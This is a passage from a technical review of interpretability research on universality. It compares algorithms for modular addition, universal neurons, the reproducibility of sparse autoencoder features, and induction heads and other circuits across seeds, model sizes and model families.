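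However, the vector is only 0.47 long, as the formula 2|cos(25π/59)| predicts. The sums 3 + 3 and 18 + 47 also equal 6. For 3 + 3, the vector has length 2 and points in the opposite direction, to 18.3°. For 18 + 47, the length is 0.05, because 18 and 47 are almost opposite each other on the circle and nearly cancel. A pizza's signal depends on a − b, unlike a clock's, which is equally strong for all three sums.

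Using several circles reduces this weakness. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely used circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 18 + 47, the factor |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| is 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 on those circles, compared with 0.03 when f = 1. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right.

### The dispute over how many algorithms there are

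Before the pizza algorithm was known, Chughtai and colleagues had extended the clock algorithm to other mathematical groups. In their version, the network turns each of the two input elements into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to the clock. A group's basic matrix representations correspond to the clock's frequencies, with one circuit for each. The researchers trained 50 networks from different seeds on the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five items. Most used two of the six available representations, but not always the same two, and none used the largest.

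Later work has partly explained why the choice varies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and their initial strength and phase determine which one dominates. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that tiny numerical differences, caused by changing the order of additions or the device used, could determine whether a network trained from a given seed learned to generalize at all. These changes did not detectably affect the average success rate.

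Zhong and colleagues argued that even the family of circuits was not universal. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the "pizza" algorithm, while those with mostly adjustable attention tended to use the "clock" algorithm. The switch was sharp, and wider networks needed more adjustable attention before they used the clock algorithm.

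The researchers classified the networks with two measures. Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the correct answer depends mainly on a − b, as it does in a pizza. Gradient symmetry is high if small changes to the two inputs affect a score in the same way, which is also typical of a pizza. Their example pizza had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetry of 99%, compared with 0.85 and 33% for their example clock. They also thought some networks might be hybrids, with a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

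Most of their networks did not fit either description. By a strict definition, only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. The circle therefore seems to recur less regularly than *Beyond Neural Collapse* suggests.

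In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about rearrangements. They reverse-engineered networks trained on the same task and concluded that the networks use cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, all the rearrangements that move the first item to third place form a coset. Since both teams studied the same task, they may have found two explanations for one mechanism, as we would expect from the work of Méloux and colleagues.

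In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues try to reconcile all of these accounts by arguing that the networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then combining the results.

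This cannot work exactly for 59, which is prime, but neurons can do something similar. Frequency 17 puts each number 17 places after the previous one on a circle of 59 places. Seven of these steps make two full turns plus one place, so 0, 7, 14 and 21 are next to one another. A neuron with that frequency is active for a run of such neighbours, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each run narrows down the answer, and several frequencies together identify it.

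They also prove a bound on how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up the clock scores for them. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found similar growth in trained networks. In their view, clocks and pizzas are two implementations of the same algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

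Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that clocks do not arise naturally in practice. They found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is close to

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

Here θₐ = 2πfa/n, θ_b = 2πfb/n, and φ and ψ are constants for that neuron. If φ = ψ, this expression equals

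(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The neuron then depends on a and b only through the sum of their two points, as in a pizza, and the possible sums form a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, a group of such neurons keeps separate information about each point, so the pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

The researchers found the disc in transformers with fixed attention and with adjustable attention, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock. In that network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons. A plain network also produced a disc when it received the sum of the two embeddings. One that received the embeddings side by side produced a torus, and its neurons were about equally active for every pair of inputs.

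Some differences between the two kinds of transformer remain, though. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured differences between networks with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. For the pairs that activate neurons most strongly, the difference between fixed and adjustable attention was only 0.03, compared with 0.29 between the two plain networks. For gradient symmetry, the corresponding differences were 0.78 and 1.35. They also found that a few neurons in the transformers with adjustable attention carry a term that depends on a + b, as in a clock.

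This suggests that supposed clocks are mostly pizzas in their first layer, with some clock-like parts. Zhong and colleagues relied largely on output scores and gradients, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied largely on first-layer neurons. The question is not settled. In July 2026, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* still cited Zhong and colleagues as having documented more than one mechanism for the task.

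### How detailed a description should be

Much of the dispute is about the level of detail at which to compare networks. The pizza network with frequencies of 17, 3 and 44 fits all of these descriptions:

| Description | Which networks it fits | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds correctly modulo 59 | All that have learned the task | The answers on the sums tested |
| Combines approximate cosets from several frequencies | Plain networks and transformers across a wide range of settings | Roughly how many frequencies the network needs |
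| Adds the two points on each circle, forming a disc | Most networks in three of the four architectures compared | That the signal is weaker for some pairs than for others |
| Forms discs with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 | Very few | Which pairs have the weakest signals |
| Has exactly these weights | One | Every output |

The broad descriptions apply widely. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to produce a picture of the sum. But the description with three specific frequencies will rarely fit a second network. For n = 59, there are 29 different frequencies, since f and 59 − f give mirror images of the same circle. There are 3,654 ways to choose three of them, so if every choice were equally likely, a second network with three frequencies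 would have a 1 in 3,654 chance of having the same ones.

A network may fit a broad description of a mechanism and still give wrong answers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) shows that the coset pattern found by Stander and colleagues ensures perfect accuracy only under several further assumptions. Stander's team had not explicitly checked how far those assumptions hold.

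Sun and Toneva describe the same trade-off in general terms. If a network is described by its complete circuit, only an identical network fits the description. If it is described only as a function from inputs to outputs, any circuit that computes the function fits, so we can't tell from a match how a network computes it. They measure how coarse a description is by how different two circuits can be while still fitting it.

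Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the disc and the torus in one class because a linear projection turns a torus into a disc, and they argue from this that universality may hold after all. The grouping is reasonable for finding what networks have in common, but it is too broad for predicting errors, because the signal depends on a − b in a disc but hardly at all in a torus. To predict whether a new network is more likely to fail on 18 + 47 than on 3 + 3, a researcher would have to establish that it forms discs and then measure its frequencies.

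## How far features and neurons recur

Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, are small enough for researchers to list the mechanisms they might use. Nobody can do that for a language model or an image classifier, so researchers compare the internals of two networks directly. They often need to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features to compare, and that training also involves random choices. The network seed fixes the random choices in training the network, and the tool seed fixes those in training the SAE.

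If a feature appears in one network's dictionary but not in another's, the second network may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it. Only the first possibility bears on universality, but both matter equally to an engineer who has to find the feature.

### Neurons in models trained from different seeds

Comparing neurons doesn't require a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the SAE's random seed can't affect the result. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each model. For every neuron in the first model of each size, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated best with its own.

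With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good even if the neurons have nothing in common. As a control, the researchers therefore combined the neurons in each layer of the other model in random proportions, which is roughly a random rotation, and looked for the best match among these mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is the average, over the other models, of

(best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

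Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation with neurons in models trained from other random seeds was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. By this measure, 1.3% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304), 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

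The models had the same architecture and training data, which made recurrence more likely. For the few neurons that passed, something close to strong universality seems to hold. A universal neuron's best correlation differed by only 0.11, on average, between the most and least similar of the other four models, so a neuron that recurred in one usually recurred in all. But four models are a small sample, and the researchers selected these neurons because they had matched.

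Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind, usually found in the first two layers, responds to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to the letter on its own and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token (a comma, for example), to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine.

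In the later layers, almost all universal neurons directly change the probabilities of a group of possible next tokens. One does this for the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Neurons that raise the probability of such a group become more common from about halfway through GPT-2 medium, but in the last layers they are outnumbered by neurons that lower it. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five seeds, and much the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so the pattern recurs more widely than the individual neurons do.

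An engineer could look for a universal neuron in a new GPT-2 model by running the same text through the old and new models and correlating their activations. This takes little compute, but it may find several matches, since many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, GPT-2 medium has 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text.

### When universal neurons form and what they do

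*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens and the same rule. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after a quarter of training to 5.7% after three quarters. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one stage were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers, so most of them can be identified long before training ends.

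The researchers also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They changed a lot, especially when the zeroed neurons were in the first layer. The researchers report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, changed little. Zeroing that many would normally ruin a language model's predictions, so this comparison is hard to trust until someone repeats it with groups of equal size. The experiment also tested each neuron only in its own model, not whether matched neurons in two models have the same effect, which an engineer would need to know.

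### Why neuron counts can understate shared features

Two networks can share a feature without sharing a neuron. Suppose one network gives the feature its own neuron, while the other spreads it over neurons that each mix k independent features of equal strength. The correlation between the first network's neuron and any one of these mixed neurons is 1/√k. When k is 5, the correlation is about 0.45, so the first network's neuron would fail the test for universality even before the researchers subtracted the baseline.

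In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a similar-sized version of Mamba, an architecture that has no attention heads and instead updates a running summary of the text. The neurons showed almost no similarity, but most of the features that SAEs extracted from the two models had a close match. Part of this gap may exist because Mamba has no exact counterpart to a transformer's neurons.

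### SAE features across language models

Pythia and Mamba use the same tokens and were trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 features on each layer of each model, then ran a million tokens through both models. They matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The average correlation between matched features was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95.

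They also ran two comparisons to separate the effect of the network from that of the SAEs. The average was 0.81 when they trained new SAEs on the same Pythia model, and 0.76 when they used a Pythia model trained from another seed. Retraining the SAEs therefore lowers the average by 0.19 from a perfect score, changing the network's seed lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. If these effects simply add up, the SAEs account for almost three quarters of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba. However, Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each entry had twice as many candidates to match in Mamba, which probably makes the effect of architecture look a little smaller than it is.

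Wang and colleagues found that pairs of entries with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Pairs that respond to more complex themes tend to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two entries respond to the same theme but with different strengths on particular examples. A cutoff high enough to exclude false matches would therefore also exclude many complex features, which are often the ones people most want to find. An entry from one of Pythia's layers usually had its best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba, so position can help narrow the search.

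Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether shared features are also arranged in the same way. They paired entries from two models by correlated activations, then dropped entries that respond mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several entries had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

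They compared the arrangement of these entries in two ways. The first measures how strongly linear combinations of the two sets of directions can be made to correlate. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, two of Google's open models, the result was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired entries at random. The second compares the distances between entries, and the result was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The arrangements are clearly related but far from identical.

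Some groups of features scored higher than others. Between a layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M, the first measure gave 0.83 for 24 features related to emotions, compared with 0.15 for the same features paired at random. In two Gemma models, 21 features related to countries scored 0.39, not significantly better than random pairing.

As another control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from Pythia-70M with SAEs from a copy whose weights were random, except those that represent the input tokens. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and these had low similarity. But the quality of the SAEs also had a large effect. With SAEs that the researchers trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed, even when both models were properly trained. With public SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% passed. When the researchers trained two SAEs from different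 seeds on the same model, the first measure averaged only 0.376 between matching layers, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores 1.

A similar arrangement might help researchers translate features from one model to another, but it wouldn't show whether a translated feature works the same way in its new network. The result covers only the minority of entries that already had a plausible partner, so it doesn't help identify the rest.

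### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

The largest comparison so far, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), covers 162 vision models, including convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects, recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer, and calculated how similar these were for each pair of images. They then broke the resulting table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each image has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and two images are similar if they score highly on the same ones. One dimension might group animals, and another might group red things.

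The researchers matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models, choosing the matches that maximized total squared cosine similarity. They corrected for chance by shuffling the images in one model. A dimension's universality is its average corrected similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, so a score of 1 would mean it recurs perfectly in all of them.

Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the decomposition on the same model typically agreed at about 0.84, so the method's inconsistency explains only part of the low scores. The researchers also applied the procedure to random noise, the images' raw pixels and untrained networks, which all scored near the bottom. The pixel baseline matters most because, without it, two models could appear to share a dimension when some photographs merely look alike.

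People also found universal dimensions easier to interpret. Participants tried to say what the 64 highest-scoring images for a dimension had in common. They found no recognizable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped images by the kind of object.

Architecture did not significantly affect universality, but the training task sometimes did. A group of 25 networks with the same architecture and data, each trained on a different task, had unusually low universality scores. Within that group, the networks trained to recognize objects or scenes scored highest. A developer who trains a vision model for an unusual task therefore can't assume that it will have the dimensions common to other vision models.

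Checking a new vision model for a universal dimension requires only the images and a standard calculation. But the dimension describes how the model groups images, and it may not correspond to a single component that an engineer could remove or measure separately. The shared dimensions are also not the most important ones, since Mahner and colleagues found practically no correlation between a dimension's universality and its contribution to the model's table of similarities.

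### When two runs of the tool disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the network fixed and changed only the random seed used to train the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each entry in an SAE has an encoder direction, which determines when the entry is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched the entries of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

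By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 entries each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their entries. Two SAEs with 131,072 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Each comparison involved a single network, so neither figure is evidence that different networks have different features. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were easy to describe in words, so a single run can miss features that look meaningful.

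Training SAEs from the same random seed can also make their agreement look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned that the SAEs in a widely used public collection for Gemma 2 all started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why another team found good matches between the SAEs of neighbouring layers.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average was about 75%, but few entries were near it. About 52% were what the researchers called stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

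Removing stable entries did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it used the reconstruction. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one, to make up for their being active less often. Unstable entries tended to respond to details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while more of the stable ones responded to phrases or broader meanings.

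Unstable entries were not just noise, though. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that when several features lie in a small subspace (a region with fewer dimensions than the whole space), SAEs can describe that subspace with different sets of features. Similarly, two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same map and use either pair to describe every location. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

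In GPT-2, the unstable entries from different runs spanned nearly the same subspace. The subspace was not very small, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space, compared with 80% for stable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this explanation may not cover every unstable entry.

The share of stable entries fell sharply in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' entries could still score highly, so reappearance is a better sign than a high description score that an entry reflects something the network has learned.

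### What moves the numbers

Gerasimov and colleagues used narrower dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose and compared only decoder directions, which probably explains much of the gap between 75% and 30% or 42%. Requiring one-to-one matches seems to matter little, since both teams got almost the same results when they matched each entry to its nearest neighbour instead.

The type of SAE matters more. Instead of penalizing activations, as the original type does, a newer type called TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each entry its own threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on the same layer of GPT-2:

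| Type of SAE | Entries active at once | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The original type is the most reproducible but explains the least. Longer training helps up to a point, but in the main TopK setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

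The choice of threshold is partly subjective. A cosine similarity of 0.7 means that two directions are 46° apart. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15, so chance does not explain matches at 0.7. But directions 46° apart can still respond to somewhat different things. For neurons, Nandan and colleagues found that after three quarters of training, 11.3% were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

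A wider SAE dictionary can share a smaller proportion of its entries but a larger number of them. Paulo and Belrose found that the proportion fell with width and concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow. In their two main examples, which come from different models, the shared entries made up 42% of the narrower dictionary (about 14,000) and 30% of the wider one (about 39,000).

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain how common features could persist as dictionaries grow. They assume that a network's representations are built from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are present in any input. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features rarer than the m-th most common. They prove that, under some further conditions, a good enough dictionary with m entries will contain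 feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. With one-to-one matching and a threshold of 0.7, 73% of the entries in one model's 4,096-entry dictionary and 69% in the other's had a match in every larger dictionary. This supports the theory but does not prove that a fixed set of features exists. The link with frequency is also less consistent in other work. Paulo and Belrose found that many orphans were active more often than entries shared by all nine SAEs.

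The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on different collections of text, each pair shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gave at most 15%. A catalogue of features would therefore have to specify the width, type and training data of the SAE that produced it, much as a materials specification fixes the critical production steps.

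Even with all of that fixed, an engineer can't compare directions across two networks by cosine similarity, because their activation spaces have different axes. The engineer would have to compare activations on the same text, as Wang and colleagues did. The reappearance rate helps show which features are worth looking for. Suppose SAEs on the new network are as reliable as those on the old one. If the new network has a feature with a 95% rate, two independent runs will both miss it only 0.25% of the time, so failing to find it in either would be good evidence that it is absent. Ten independent runs would all miss a feature with a 5% rate about 60% of the time even if the network had it, so failing to find it would be very weak evidence.

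## How far circuits recur across seeds, sizes and architectures

Two networks with the same features may connect them differently, so circuits need to be compared separately. The best candidate for a standard part among circuits is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the input.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the words "plum seven" and, many lines later, "plum" again. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "seven":

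1. At "seven", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds a record that this token was "plum".
2. At the second "plum", an induction head searches the earlier positions for one with a record of "plum". It finds "seven" and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies "seven" to the output, which makes it a more likely prediction.

The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so it has to be in a later layer. A one-layer transformer therefore cannot form this pair. The rule works for any two tokens, including two that never appeared together in training.

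*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tests for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens and then repeating it. Because the sequence has no grammar or meaning, repetition is almost the only pattern a head can use. A head passes if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and its output makes that token more likely.

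Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a quicker version that measures only attention. Let A(i, j) be the share of a head's attention that goes from position i to position j. If the sequence has L tokens, the head's score is the average of

A(i, i − L + 1)

over all positions i in the second copy. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the same token would instead score highly on A(i, i − L), and a previous-token head on A(i, i − 1). One pass over some cheap text can therefore sort every head in a model into rough types.

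The test identifies induction heads by their behaviour, not their mechanism. Olsson and colleagues defined them this way because analysing the weights is much harder in large models. A head could pass without relying on a previous-token head, and its behaviour on random tokens may be only part of what it does on ordinary text. Some heads that passed also seemed to match patterns that were similar, but not identical, to earlier ones.

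Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, the improvement shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, so it is clearer that they have induction heads than how much they depend on them. Because the 34 models differed in size and design, they do not give a lower bound on how often induction heads form.

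Later researchers found induction heads in the Pythia models and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. But a high attention score is not enough to show that a head helps the model predict repeated text. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a head with the right attention pattern in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, yet when the first token of a random pair appeared again, the model predicted the second token worse than random guessing would have. Ablating as many as 20 heads made no meaningful difference. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless found induction heads contributing to the same model's circuit for identifying indirect objects, so the heads may be useful in some texts and not in others.

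Mamba can also continue repeated sequences, although it has no attention heads. It keeps a running summary of the text, called the state, and each layer has a small convolution that mixes every token with the three before it. Wang and colleagues, who compared Mamba's features with Pythia's, traced the circuit by giving the model a sequence in which token B followed token A and swapping in activations from a sequence in which something else followed A. Replacing the state had the largest effect in layer 17 of 24. Within that layer, the input that mattered came from the position just after B, where the convolution had mixed A and B. When A appeared again, the model used A to look up B in the state.

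Wang and colleagues conclude that both architectures run the same algorithm, because each stores B together with the token before it and later uses that token to retrieve B. A transformer joins the two tokens at B's position, while Mamba writes them into its state one token later. The architecture does not force this delay, and the researchers do not know why it happens, though they also saw it in an early look at the indirect-object task. They compared the circuits only qualitatively, in one Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The attention score does not help find the circuit in Mamba, so an engineer would need a different test for each architecture to identify it.

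### When heads form, and where

The best evidence on seeds comes from Trott, who compared nine training runs of each Pythia size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In each model, he took the head that attended most to the previous token and plotted its score for this behavior over training. In nearly every run, the score rose sharply around step 1,000, after the model had seen about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the amount of training explained 95% of the variation in scores across all the models and training stages.

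The plots for models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes averaged 0.95. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores. These correlations are weak evidence of similarity, since any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. The checkpoints nearest to the rise are at steps 512 and 1,000, so small differences in timing would be hard to see.

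Location varied much more. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, they tended only weakly to be near the middle of the network. The results on location also changed when Trott used a different measure of attention to the previous token, whereas the results on timing did not. Knowing where a head is in one model is therefore little help in finding its counterpart in another, but this is not a serious obstacle for an engineer, because the test scores every head anyway.

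Timing is consistent for more specialized heads too. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues found that most induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The name mover heads of the indirect-object circuit appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The models became able to do tasks that depend on each type of head at about the same time as the heads appeared, or shortly afterwards. All of these models were trained on the same data, which may explain much of the agreement.

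### What stays constant as a model trains and grows

Tigges and colleagues studied circuits for four tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At many stages of training, they estimated how much each connection in the model mattered, then kept the smallest set that preserved 80% of the model's performance.

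The heads in these circuits kept changing during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, a type that turns "11" into "12" or "Thursday" into "Friday", faded towards the end of training while a head in layer 11 took over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout. An engineer who has labelled a model's heads would therefore have to recheck the labels after any further training.

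To test whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, the researchers divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps and measured how much of each step's total effect came from the known types of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It did not shift suddenly when heads swapped roles. The algorithm thus looks stable, although a share of 50% leaves half of a step's effect to heads the researchers had not classified, and those could differ from model to model.

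Larger models also had circuits with more components. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task, though it was based on only a handful of model sizes. The extra heads mostly duplicated roles that other heads already had, so a measurement of what one name mover head contributes in a small model will probably overstate what one contributes in a large model.

Pythia-160M also did the indirect-object task without the duplicate token heads that the larger models used. Copy suppression heads, which make a token less likely if the model is about to repeat it from earlier in the text, differed in their effect. In GPT-2 small they make the correct name less likely and hurt performance, while in Pythia they make the wrong name less likely and help. So a correctly identified head of a known type can have the opposite effect on the same task in another family of models. Sun and Toneva's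 test, which compares algorithms without naming them, also separated GPT-2 from Pythia on this task.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show less consistency. They also studied only one family of models. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested consistency across scale in a more practical way, by mapping a circuit from a smaller model onto a larger one. This worked best between the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, where the mapped circuits were often about as good as those found directly in the larger model. The results were weaker for larger gaps in size, and much weaker in Qwen2.5.

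### Differences between families of models

Studies from 2026 that compare models from different developers give more reason for caution. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Every model was right at least 98% of the time. They then swapped the two numbers, which reversed the answer, and replaced one head's output with its output on the original question. A head would score 1 if this fully restored the original answer.

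In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head scored above 0.08. Three more Qwen models, with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters, also had one or two leading heads. In all four models, these heads were 60% to 67% of the way through the network. In plots of the models' activations along their two main directions of variation, "yes" and "no" questions were mixed together before the leading heads' layer and separate after it, which suggests that these heads compute the answer.

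Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B looked different. The two kinds of question were already separate two layers before Llama's leading head, and partly separate about seven layers before Gemma's, so those heads could at most amplify an existing answer. All six models depended strongly on the first digit of each number, which usually decides the comparison.

The contrast between the families is less clear than Bhardia and colleagues suggest. Llama's two best heads scored 0.23 and 0.09, a wider gap than the 0.22 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B, so these scores give no reason to think that Llama spreads the work over more heads. There is some reason to think Gemma does, because its best head scored only 0.08. An answer could also be present in the Qwen models before the leading heads without showing up in the two main directions. The Llama and Gemma models also differed from the others in more than family. They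 were the two largest of the six, and their developers had trained both further to follow instructions. The study was small and presented at a student workshop, but it shows that models with nearly identical accuracy can look quite different inside.

Venkatesh attributes such differences to how the models implement attention. An attention head uses "queries" to search earlier positions, "keys" for the queries to match, and "values" that hold what it will copy. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads share them to save memory. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, the most important first, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage on three tasks:

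| Model | Attention | Indirect objects | Repeated pairs | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The facts were simple, such as the capital of France, and every model in the same family could recall them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh's results table gives one ablation, but the text gives eight.

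Factual recall also changed abruptly with size within Qwen2.5, so conclusions drawn from the smallest model would have been badly wrong for a model only three times its size. Ablating all the attention heads in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, by 97% in the next and by 93% in the largest. The most important head was in the fifth layer of the smallest model but in the first layer of the other two.

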